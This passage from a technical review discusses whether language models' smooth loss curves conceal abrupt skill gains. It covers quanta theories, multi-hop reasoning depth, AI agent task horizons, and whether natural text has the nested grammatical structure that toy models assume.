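| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA, chosen directions | 97% | 36% |

So POLCA could have found almost no hidden breakthroughs, and with random directions it found almost none. Those directions still separated the carries well, so finding a meaningful skill doesn't imply finding a late jump.

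The choice of directions may also favour jumps, because a small movement of the weights can change the loss a great deal along a direction where the slope changes quickly. Kangaslahti and colleagues also discarded every token whose loss rose along the direction, which removed 47 percent of the tokens on average. This guarantees that the loss falls for the remaining tokens, but not that it falls suddenly.

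A breakthrough, as defined, doesn't have to be sudden either. The definition uses a formula from the BERT study of syntactic attention that finds the sharpest upward bend in any curve, however gentle. That study applied the formula to rising scores. For a falling loss, the formula as printed marks where the drop levels off rather than where it begins, so some of the late breakthroughs could have started before step 1,000.

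The second experiment used a model with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 usable directions, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. The curves along single directions changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens was smooth. Grouping by ordinary loss revealed jumps only very early in training.

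These results show that smooth loss curves can contain abrupt components, even for single tokens. It is less clear how these components relate to the model's abilities, because the weights always move in many directions at once and the model's output never reflects the change along one direction alone. A researcher could test for a link by blocking movement along one direction during training and checking whether the corresponding skill fails to appear.

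### Units that are on or off

Minniti and colleagues look for quanta in a way that doesn't require the network to learn them suddenly. They trained a small transformer on 300 numbers to turn numerals into words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". For each word $e$ that it had to predict and each interval $t$ of training, they estimated how much the update to the weights in one layer should have lowered the loss. They then approximated the resulting table of values, $P(e,t)$, by a sum over units $q$:

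$$P(e,t) \approx \sum_q a_q(e)\,\rho_q(t), \qquad a_q(e)\in\{0,1\},\quad \rho_q(t)\ge 0.$$

Here $a_q(e)$ is 1 if the word depends on unit $q$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\rho_q(t)$ is the progress on that unit during the interval. The formula assumes that each word either depends on a unit or doesn't, but it lets $\rho_q$ have any shape over time, so gradual learning was a possible outcome.

The method found 13 units. The network made nearly all its progress on three of them in the first interval, and learned the others between about step 250 and step 1,500 of a 5,000-step run. Minniti and colleagues describe the average of these curves as visibly step-like. Units that mattered for fewer words tended to come later, as the quanta account predicts.

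Their theory accounts for difficulty as well as frequency. The time needed to learn a unit is proportional to $\kappa_q/p_q$, where $p_q$ is how often the unit is used and $\kappa_q$ is its difficulty given what the network already knows. In a parity experiment, when composite tasks were only slightly more common than the basic tasks they were built from, the network always learned the basic tasks first. When the composites were five times as common, it learned the composite first in 73 of 96 cases. A network can therefore learn a composite task without first learning the basic tasks it is built from.

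The on-off assumption did less well. The 13 units explained 45 to 53 percent of the variation in the table, depending on the layer, while the same number of unrestricted components explained 75 to 79 percent. Part of this gap arises because unrestricted components can be negative, and about a fifth of the table's total magnitude is negative. The rest suggests that words depend on the units to different degrees. The number of units also depends on a cutoff. The method stops adding units when the next one would explain less than 3 percent of the variation in its layer, and lowering the cutoff to 1 percent gives 22 units.

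Minniti and colleagues used the 13 units to build a simplified model that chose the same next word as the transformer 85 percent of the time. But it got only 46 percent of complete numbers right, compared with the transformer's 70 percent, so the units leave out part of what the network had learned.

They have not tried the method on ordinary text or checked whether a second training run yields the same units. If it doesn't, the units summarize one run rather than skills that networks generally learn.

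## Do tasks with more steps improve more abruptly?

If a smooth average loss hides abrupt gains, tasks with many steps are a natural place to look for them. Several of the accounts predict that tasks with greater compositional depth, meaning more operations applied one after another, should become solvable later and should improve more suddenly once they start to improve. Evidence that deeper tasks improve later is easy to mistake for evidence that they improve more suddenly, because any rise looks steep after a long flat stretch.

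### Delay and sharpness

Delay is the amount of data, training or model size that a network needs to reach a given score, such as 50 percent. A simple measure of sharpness is the amount needed to reach 90 percent divided by the amount needed to reach 10 percent. A smaller ratio means a sharper rise.

In the toy models, tasks with more steps improve later, but not always more abruptly. In Okawa and colleagues' formula for image attributes, the climb spans a 22-fold increase in training time for one component but only a 3-fold increase for ten. In the Random Hierarchy Model, each extra level multiplies the amount of data needed, but the transition spans about the same factor in shallow and deep grammars. In Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for exact match, adding steps also moves the curve without making it steeper.

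The difference comes from how quickly the error on a single step falls toward zero. In Okawa and colleagues' formula, the chance that a component is still missing shrinks exponentially, so once the model has learned most components, it learns the rest with relatively little extra training. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss on each step falls more slowly, as a power law.

### Multiplication and logic puzzles

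An early study of depth, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list, no two of them adjacent, to get the largest sum. The researchers drew each problem as a graph that leads from the input through intermediate results to the answer. The depth of a problem is the longest path through its graph. Its average parallelism is the number of points in the graph divided by the depth, which indicates how much work has to happen side by side.

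Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on small problems to nearly zero on large ones. ChatGPT got 55 percent of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and GPT-4 got 59 percent. These scores are now outdated, and they were measured after training, so they can't show how suddenly any model learned to multiply. Other things also changed along with depth. Larger multiplications have longer answers, and accuracy fell as average parallelism rose.

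Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data, but failed on larger ones. They continued one run for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, to see whether the ability to solve larger problems would appear late, as in grokking, but it did not.

They analyzed partly correct answers and found that the models had learned to guess the first and last digits of a product from the matching digits of the two factors. This matters for the dispute about partial credit, because a partial score could rise smoothly through progress on these easy digits alone, with none on the middle digits, which take many steps.

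### Chains of facts

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions that chain several facts, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Each fact in the chain is one hop, so this question has two hops.

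The larger of their two datasets has 500 people in five layers of 100. Twenty relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher", link each person to randomly chosen people in the next layer, and every question starts from someone in the bottom layer. The training data contains all the single facts and a random sample of the questions, and the test uses questions outside that sample. Every answer is one token long, so exact match doesn't penalise deeper questions for answer length.

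Yao and colleagues counted a task as learned at 80 percent accuracy. The table shows how many training questions this took. Each range runs from the largest number that was too few to the smallest that was enough.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Per combination of relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | at most 20,000 | at most 50 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 100,000 to 200,000 | 13 to 25 |
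| 4 | 16 million | 1 to 2 million | 6 to 13 |

Four-hop questions required about ten times as much training data as three-hop questions, which required at least five times as much as two-hop questions. This is clear evidence that tasks with more steps are learned later, but it doesn't show that they improve more sharply. With three hops, accuracy rose from 5 to 95 percent as the number of training questions doubled from 100,000 to 200,000. With four hops, it rose from 6 to 100 percent as the number doubled from 1 to 2 million. Both rises happened within a single doubling, so comparing their sharpness would require training sets of intermediate sizes.

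The amount of data also affected when the model improved during training. On three-hop questions, a model trained on 400,000 questions had perfect accuracy by step 5,000, while one trained on 200,000 was still at about 10 percent at that step.

### More steps or more combinations?

Each extra hop gives the model one more fact to chain and multiplies the number of possible combinations of relations by twenty. To separate these effects, Yao and colleagues went back to four-hop questions but allowed only one relation at the first hop and one at the second. The model still had to chain four facts, but 20,000 questions were now enough. The number of questions needed rose quickly as they allowed more relations. The researchers conclude that questions with more hops need more data mainly because there are more combinations of relations.

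This comparison doesn't quite hold depth constant. If the first two relations never vary, each starting person always leads to the same person two hops later, and the model can learn that link as a single fact. That leaves a shorter chain, with the same 40,000 possible questions as the two-hop task.

The experiment still rules out some explanations other than depth. Answer length can't explain the delay, because it never changed. The rarity of single facts can't explain it either, because all the models trained on the same facts. Each combination of relations becomes rarer as chains get longer, but the models needed fewer examples per combination for deeper questions, so they must have reused something across combinations rather than memorizing each one separately.

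The models' internal activity shows that they reused a process of looking up one fact after another through the layers. In a model that could answer four-hop questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the activity in one layer with activity from a question that had a different person at one point in the chain. Changing the first person had the most effect in the first layer, the second person mainly in the second and third layers, and later people in deeper layers.

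Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers $L$ eventually has to grow with the number of hops $k$:

$$L \geq \frac{k}{8pdH},$$

where $p$ is the number of bits per stored value, $d$ the length of the vectors and $H$ the number of heads per layer. The proof assumes that attention doesn't depend on which person the question is about. For the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound describes a trend and doesn't limit a model that has to make four hops.

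The order of training changed how much data the models needed. When they practised two-hop questions first and longer ones later, 100,000 four-hop questions were enough instead of 2 million. When the same shorter questions were mixed in from the start, the models still needed 2 million. Both methods used the same two-hop and three-hop questions and the same length of training, so missing evidence can't explain the twentyfold difference. That gap better fits the training account, in which the model struggles to build a long circuit all at once even when the data determines what the circuit should do. In Michaud and colleagues' parity experiment, by contrast, mixing in the basic problems was enough to make the composite one learnable.

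The number of operations also doesn't predict difficulty in Baherwani and colleagues' parity task, where the parity of all 32 input bits was easier to learn than the parity of most smaller groups of bits. Picozzi's randomised experiment is better evidence of delayed learning, but it varied the length of word sequences, not the number of steps in a calculation.

### Steps that a network can skip

A network may not solve a two-step question in two steps. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied 18 two-step tasks, such as finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish, or finding a film's director and then the director's year of birth. They looked for the intermediate result by converting the activity in each layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into the words it most resembled.

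In the translation task, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. In the film task, the director's name never appeared, even when the model gave the right year, so the model seemed to go straight from the film to the year. Such shortcuts were most common on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's representation brought it close to the answer's representation. The first decoding method could miss an intermediate result stored in another form, but a second decoding method and an intervention on the model's activity gave similar results.

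If this is right, some tasks, but not all, can be computed in fewer sequential steps than their definitions contain. Two tasks with the same number of defined steps could then become solvable at very different times. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate result was present.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also measured how often models failed to combine two steps that they could do separately. On questions where the model got each step right separately, the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, got the combination wrong 72 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the largest, with 405 billion. Multiplying the success rates of the two steps would predict almost no failures on these questions, so connecting the steps must be a separate difficulty.

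The failure rate fell gradually as model size increased. Each increase brought a smaller improvement, and there was none between 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned 405-billion version. This trend is the opposite of an abrupt gain, but each failure rate is an average over four tasks of 100 questions each, so a jump on one task could be hard to see.

### Writing the steps down

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it answers immediately, it has to fit all the steps into one pass through them. If it writes an intermediate result first, that result becomes part of the input for the next pass. A model that has written "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" only has to look up Robert's instructor. Written reasoning can turn a four-hop question into four one-hop questions, and the model can carry out more steps in a row by writing more.

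Whether writing out the steps makes progress more gradual should depend on what made it abrupt. If the obstacle was learning a deep circuit, written steps remove much of it, and the ability should appear earlier. But unless the model corrects its mistakes, every written step still has to be right, so any abruptness due to the product formula would remain.

The evidence so far concerns levels of performance rather than the shape of learning curves. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's comparison, GPT-4o failed to combine known steps 49 percent of the time, while o4-mini, a model from the same generation that reasons in writing before it answers, failed 18 percent of the time. For DeepSeek's models, the failure rate was 41 percent without written reasoning and 31 percent with it. The paired models may differ in other ways, so written reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

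In Dziri and colleagues' experiments, training GPT-3 on fully worked solutions did not help it with larger problems. It was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on deeper or wider ones. Neither study compares how the same model improves during training with and without written steps, so neither shows whether written steps make improvement more gradual.

Written reasoning may also change how errors spread. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the error rate on later steps in models that don't reason in writing first. The steps in these models were clearly not independent. By contrast, Qwen3's accuracy in its reasoning mode was still relatively stable at turn 100.

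### Longer tasks for AI agents

For recent systems, the best-known measure related to depth is the time a task takes a human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents, which are language models that use tools and take many actions, on tasks mainly from programming and related fields. For each agent, they fitted an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80 percent horizon is defined similarly.

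Their results suggest that longer tasks become solvable later but not more abruptly. The 80 percent horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50 percent horizons, and the two grew at almost the same pace, doubling every 204 and 207 days. Agents' success rate on tasks of a given length therefore takes about 13 to 18 months to climb from 50 to 80 percent, the time the horizons need to double two to two and a half times. The calculation gives the same result for ten-minute and ten-hour tasks. It describes averages over many tasks, so success on any single task could still appear suddenly.

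The growth has since sped up. METR (2026), the organisation behind the measurements, used a larger set of tasks and estimated that the 50 percent horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. If the ratio between the two horizons stays the same, faster doubling means that success rates climb faster on tasks of every length.

The time a task takes a human is only a rough measure of how many steps it has. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In their fit to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, then rose for longer tasks. Extending an agent's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

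### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the fall in success with task length. Suppose that a task consists of many small steps, that failing any of them is fatal, and that the chance of failure is the same for every minute of human time. The success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

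where $T_{50}$ is the 50 percent horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

This prediction can be compared with measurements on METR's original set of tasks:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 figures | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
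| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2026 figures | 55 min | 18 min | 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The 2025 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, and the later ones come from *The Ineliminable Anchor*. The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 appears in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits the constant rate well, but Opus 4.5 doesn't. Its 50 percent horizon is very uncertain, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. With a constant rate, even the lower end would predict an 80 percent horizon of 35 minutes, although the two horizons come from one fitted curve and can't vary independently. A note from METR (2026) describes a correction that lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The table's figures for Opus 4.5 predate the correction, so the exact size of the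 mismatch is uncertain.

The mismatch counts against a version of the product formula in which every minute of every task carries the same independent risk. A natural alternative is that the risk falls as an agent gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted the METR data with the curve

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}},$$

where $s$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if $\kappa = 1$ and falls if $\kappa$ is smaller. He found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The value for Opus 4.5 was similar to those of other models, and $\kappa = 0.6$ would predict an 80 percent horizon of about 44 minutes, still longer than the 27 measured.

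In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the idea of a constant hazard rate because of Hamilton's analysis. He was still puzzled by the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons.

### Unequal tasks

But a falling curve of this kind doesn't show what happens within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 40 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each kind. Averaged over both kinds, its 80 percent horizon is 29 minutes and its 50 percent horizon is 214 minutes. The ratio is 0.14, far below 0.32, even though the agent never becomes more reliable as it works. Nearly all the long tasks it completes are of the easier kind. Ord pointed out this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

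Tasks do differ this much. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this point. If the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, the type of curve METR uses is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. The curve for Opus 4.5 meets this condition, so it can't be used to tell whether the agent's steps are independent.

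Repeated runs provide more information. If an agent fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ on a task of length $t$, it succeeds twice in a row with probability

$$e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda t} = e^{-\lambda(2t)}.$$

That is also its chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long with the same failure rate. Averaging over easy and hard tasks doesn't change this, as long as the mix is the same at every length. The horizon for two successes should therefore be half the horizon for one. If the failure rate falls over the course of a task, this horizon should be even shorter.

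For leading models, Zhao's typical estimates imply that it was only about 1.3 times shorter on METR's original tasks and 1.4 times shorter on the newer ones. These results suggest that the risk rises with length, contrary to the reading Ord had adopted. But the newer data gave no clear evidence of a rising risk when Zhao used only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times. The method also assumes that the runs are independent and that the mix of difficulty doesn't change with length. AI assistants did much of the derivation for this preprint, though Zhao checked the proofs.

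Even if the estimate is right, it has two possible explanations. Mistakes could accumulate, so that an agent becomes more likely to fail the longer it works. Or tasks that take humans longer could be harder for an AI from the first minute. Zhao suggests distinguishing these by running agents repeatedly on the same task, cut off at several points.

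## Does real text have the structure that the models assume?

The designer of a toy model builds in the property that makes performance jump, such as classes of concepts or nested rules. The model's prediction carries over to language models only if natural text shares that property. Nobody can measure the property directly in ordinary text, just as nobody can directly count the steps in an agent's task, which researchers measure instead by how long it takes a human.

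Nested rules have consequences that researchers can measure, even though nobody can write down all the production rules of English. Most of this work concerns the Random Hierarchy Model, which predicts how strongly tokens at different distances depend on each other and how much data a network needs to use that dependence.

### Predicting the last token

Language models are trained without labels, unlike the networks in the classification experiments. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) therefore trains networks to predict the last token of a string from the tokens before it. It uses the same grammar, with $v$ symbols at each level, $m$ equally likely rules per symbol and $s$ symbols per rule.

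Without labels, the network has to rely on correlations between tokens. If $X_d$ is the last token and $X_{d-t}$ the token $t$ places before it, the correlation for a pair of symbols $\mu$ and $\nu$ is

$$C_t(\mu,\nu) = \mathbb{P}\{X_{d-t}=\mu,\,X_d=\nu\} - \mathbb{P}\{X_{d-t}=\mu\}\,\mathbb{P}\{X_d=\nu\},$$

which is zero if the two tokens are independent. Its typical size depends on how far apart the tokens are in the tree of rules. If their closest shared ancestor is $\ell$ levels up, it is

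$$\tilde C_\ell \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{v^3\,m^{2\ell-1}}}, \qquad f = \frac{m}{v^{s-1}},$$

where $f$ is the share of all possible sequences of $s$ symbols that the grammar allows. Each extra level adds one more random choice on both branches of the tree and divides the correlation by $m$.

In a dataset of $P$ strings, chance alone produces correlations of about $1/\sqrt{v^2P}$. The network can detect the true correlation at level $\ell$ only if it is larger than this, which takes about

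$$P_\ell \approx \frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1-f}$$

strings. As in classification, the network can group synonyms by their correlations, here with the last token instead of the label, and then work with the hidden symbols they come from. These are closer to the last token in the tree, so their correlations with it are stronger and the next level is easier to find.

Each new level also narrows down the last token. The right symbol always remains possible, and a wrong one remains possible only if it would complete a sequence that the grammar allows in that place. The average number of candidates is therefore

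$$N_\ell = 1 + (v-1)\,\frac{m N_{\ell-1}-1}{v^s-1}, \qquad N_0 = v,$$

and the loss is at most $\ln N_\ell$. With 32 symbols, eight rules per symbol and two symbols per rule, the formulas give:

| Levels in range | Usable context | Strings needed | Candidates left | Loss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 32 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 1 token | about 340 | 8.7 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 3 tokens | about 22,000 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
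| 3 | 7 tokens | about 1.4 million | 1.7 | 0.54 |

Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on this kind of data. As the dataset grew, the loss fell in steps that agreed well qualitatively with the predicted dataset sizes and loss levels. Networks given only the last few tokens showed the first steps and then stopped improving, so the later steps must come from using a longer context.

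### From steps to a power law

In a grammar with many levels, the steps settle into a regular pattern. Each further level takes $m^2$ times as much data and multiplies the excess loss by $f$, which gives

$$L - L_\infty \propto P^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln(1/f)}{2\ln m}.$$

In the example, multiplying the data by 64 cuts the excess loss to a quarter, so $\alpha = 1/3$. On logarithmic axes, the loss curve is a staircase that follows a straight line. Its steps are equal except for the early ones, which are smaller. The first step reduces the excess loss to about 60 percent of its previous value, and the third to about 33 percent.

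Unlike the jumps in the quanta account, these steps should show up in the average loss, because learning a new level of rules improves predictions in general. The loss curves of real language models don't have these steps. If nested rules explain the power law in those curves, something must smooth out the steps.

### Shakespeare and Wikipedia

Cagnetta and Wyart proposed that one part of the theory holds for any text whose correlations weaken with distance. The size of the dataset should limit the range of context a network can use, because beyond a certain distance the true correlations are too weak to distinguish from noise.

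They tested this on lines from Shakespeare's plays and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, treating each character as a token. For each distance, they counted how often every pair of characters occurred and took the root mean square of the correlations. In Shakespeare, it fell with distance as $t^{-\beta}$, with $\beta \approx 1.4$. Setting this equal to the noise, which falls as $P^{-1/2}$, gives a usable context of

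$$t^*(P) \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

Doubling the usable context should therefore take about seven times as much text ($2^{2.8} \approx 7$). For Wikipedia, where $2\beta \approx 3.1$, it should take almost nine times as much.

The researchers then trained transformers with context windows of different lengths. With a long window, the loss followed a power law in the amount of data. With a shorter window, the loss departed from the power law and levelled off, at a dataset size that grew with the length of the window. When they rescaled the axes using the value of $\beta$ from the character counts, the loss curves for different windows coincided in both collections.

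A statistic of the text predicted where the loss curves of trained networks would level off, which is a real success. It did not predict how steeply the curves would fall, and the slope, about 0.095 for Wikipedia, came from the curves themselves.

Cagnetta and Wyart note that context-free rules describe most but not all of the syntax of natural languages. Their model also assumes that every string has a tree of the same shape, that all rules are equally likely and that no sequence has two possible origins. Real text meets none of these conditions, and they say the correlations fall in steps because of these assumptions. They also had no proof that gradient descent learns the way they describe. The later proof by Ren and colleagues covers only classification, with layers trained one at a time.

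*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) drops the assumption of a fixed tree by letting symbols expand into either two or three others. Deep networks still needed about as much data as the theory predicts. But the task was again to classify whole strings, so the result doesn't show whether next-token prediction would still improve in steps.

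### Transformers and convolutional networks

The exponent also depends on the network. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, compared transformers with convolutional networks whose layers matched the grammar. Both received new strings at every training step, and both improved in visible steps. But each further level took $m^2$ times as much data in transformers and only $m$ times as much in convolutional networks, so the exponent was twice as large:

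$$\alpha_{\text{transformer}} = \frac{\ln(1/f)}{2\ln m}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{convolutional}} = \frac{\ln(1/f)}{\ln m}.$$

For example, the predicted exponents are 0.5 and 1 for a grammar with 16 symbols and four rules per symbol. The measured curves agreed well with the formulas for several grammars.

The researchers attribute the difference to the convolutional network's reuse of weights. Once the network has learned the synonyms close to the last token, where the correlations are strongest, it recognises them everywhere in the string. It can then detect correlations between the last token and distant hidden symbols. The transformer has to start from the weaker correlations between the last token and distant tokens.

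To test this explanation, the researchers trained networks that read the same groups of symbols but had separate weights for every position. These networks matched the convolutional networks for the first two steps, then improved more slowly, at the same rate as transformers. The optimizer could not explain the difference, because transformers had the same exponent with Adam and with plain gradient descent.

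Developers nevertheless use transformers for almost all large language models. One possible reason is that real sentences lack the rigid layout that helps the convolutional networks. The researchers suggest that attention could have an advantage when the shape of the tree varies.

### Exponents from text statistics

The 2024 tests left the slope of the loss curve unexplained. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict it by adding a second statistic, the conditional entropy $H_n$. This is the uncertainty about the next token that remains for an ideal predictor that knows the previous $n$ tokens. They assume that it approaches its floor as

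$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}.$$

If a network quickly learns to make good use of all the context within its range, its loss is roughly the conditional entropy at that range. Substituting $n = t^*(P) \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$ gives

$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

For the Random Hierarchy Model, the formula $\gamma/(2\beta)$ gives the transformer exponent derived above. Each level of the hierarchy multiplies the distance by $s$, divides the correlation by $m$ and multiplies the excess loss by $f$, so $\beta = \ln m/\ln s$ and $\gamma = \ln(1/f)/\ln s$.

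The experiments used WikiText-103 and TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tokens were words and pieces of words. The researchers obtained $\beta$ from counts of token pairs. Most long sequences are too rare to count, so to obtain $\gamma$ they trained language models on as much of the text as possible and measured the loss with exactly $n$ tokens of context. Different architectures gave similar values, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text.

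They then trained transformers on datasets of different sizes and compared the slope of the loss with the predicted slope. The table gives the slope measured over the five smallest datasets and over all the datasets (12 for TinyStories and 8 for WikiText).

| Text | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted exponent | Measured, five smallest | Measured, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.149 to 0.175 |
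| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.116 to 0.166 | 0.132 to 0.155 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The agreement is good, especially for a formula with no constant fitted to the loss curves. The formula also correctly predicts a steeper slope for the simple stories than for Wikipedia. By comparison, the quanta account derives one exponent from another but provides no way to calculate either from the text.

Two further results support the derivation. The loss curves for different amounts of context fell onto a single curve when rescaled with $\gamma$ and $\beta$. One exception was a Llama-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with a $\beta$ of 0.6 to 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. The second result is that with 12 or fewer tokens of context, the loss approached its floor faster than the overall loss fell, as the theory requires.

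The prediction involves some choices, however. The correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and another beyond it, and the researchers used only the first. They estimated $\gamma$ for WikiText from three points.

The theory also concerns the loss above the floor, but the researchers didn't subtract a floor when they fitted $\gamma$ and the loss curves. The comparison can still be valid, because a floor flattens both curves in a similar way. But the exponents describe only the range of data in the experiment, and the slope of the loss curve should get shallower with more data. On TinyStories, it did get shallower when the fit included larger datasets. The researchers expect this flattening once the usable context approaches the length of the window, though a floor would have the same effect.

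Even the largest datasets made only a few tens of tokens of context usable, enough for a few sentences. Current models train on trillions of tokens and read more than 100,000 at once, and it is not known whether the same formula applies at that scale.

### Trees trained on stories

None of these statistics identifies a tree. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how well a tree-structured model can predict real text. Their "tree-gram" predicts a token from a limited number of preceding ones. It merges neighbouring vectors level by level, following a fixed tree, and then passes the result back down to the position of the missing token. It learns its hidden symbols from the text, whereas the Random Hierarchy Model specifies them in advance.

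With up to roughly seven tokens of context, tree-grams did about as well on TinyStories as the best available predictors, and much better than older methods based on short word sequences. They also beat shallow transformers with the same number of parameters. With longer contexts, deep transformers were clearly better. Das and colleagues say they may not have found the best way to train tree-grams.

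Seven tokens of context correspond to a tree with only three levels, so the result is weak evidence for deep nesting. The shape of the tree also mattered little, since seven shapes that grouped the words differently reached nearly the same loss. When the model could select among 36,720 shapes, it concentrated on a few, but which ones depended on the random seed. If English syntax determined the best tree, we would expect different runs to concentrate on the same shapes. Das and colleagues caution against reading any linguistic meaning into the shapes.

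Tree-grams are therefore evidence that combining words hierarchically is an efficient way to predict text, but not that the model has found the language's hierarchy. Larger vectors also lowered the loss smoothly, without a jump that could mark the discovery of a rule.

### Nested rules or just distance?

None of the tests on real text found separate steps. The correlations in Shakespeare and TinyStories fell smoothly with distance, apart from a small peak at around ten tokens in the 2026 measurements, and the loss fell smoothly with the amount of data. The tests support the smooth curve that the models' steps follow, but they leave open whether real text has such steps.

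Steps could be hidden if the transitions at successive levels overlap, as they can when a network generates strings. The exponents measured on TinyStories imply that doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data and lowers the loss by about 20 percent. If each doubling added one level of grammar, the transitions would probably be close enough to merge into a smooth curve.

Uneven rule frequencies would also make gains less sudden. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, made some rules at one level of the grammar much more common than others, with frequencies proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$. In classification, this removed the abrupt gain. After a long initial phase whose length depends on the hierarchy, the error fell gradually as $P^{-a/(1+a)}$, because the network needed more data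 to learn rarer rules. The quanta account has the same data exponent, so nested rules and separate skills can produce the same slope.

A correct prediction from $\gamma$ and $\beta$ doesn't show that text has nested rules either. The derivation assumes only that correlations and a conditional entropy follow power laws, and that the network learns quickly within its range. Nested rules can produce such statistics, but other processes might too. Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) cite work by Yüksel and colleagues (2025) on Markov chains, in which each token depends directly on earlier ones and there are no hidden symbols. Networks also learned this dependence in stages when it weakened with distance.

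The levelling-off with short context windows is more informative than the slope because the quanta account doesn't predict it. But the account could still fit this result if skills that need a long context are also rare.

According to Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart's theory, uneven rule frequencies in next-token prediction, unlike in classification, should change only local details of the loss curve, not its overall slope. In the quanta account, the frequencies determine the slope. A sharper test would therefore be to resample a large collection of text so that rare constructions become more common, keeping the sentences intact, and see whether the slope changes. Researchers would have to check that $\gamma$ and $\beta$ stayed the same, because otherwise both accounts would predict a change.
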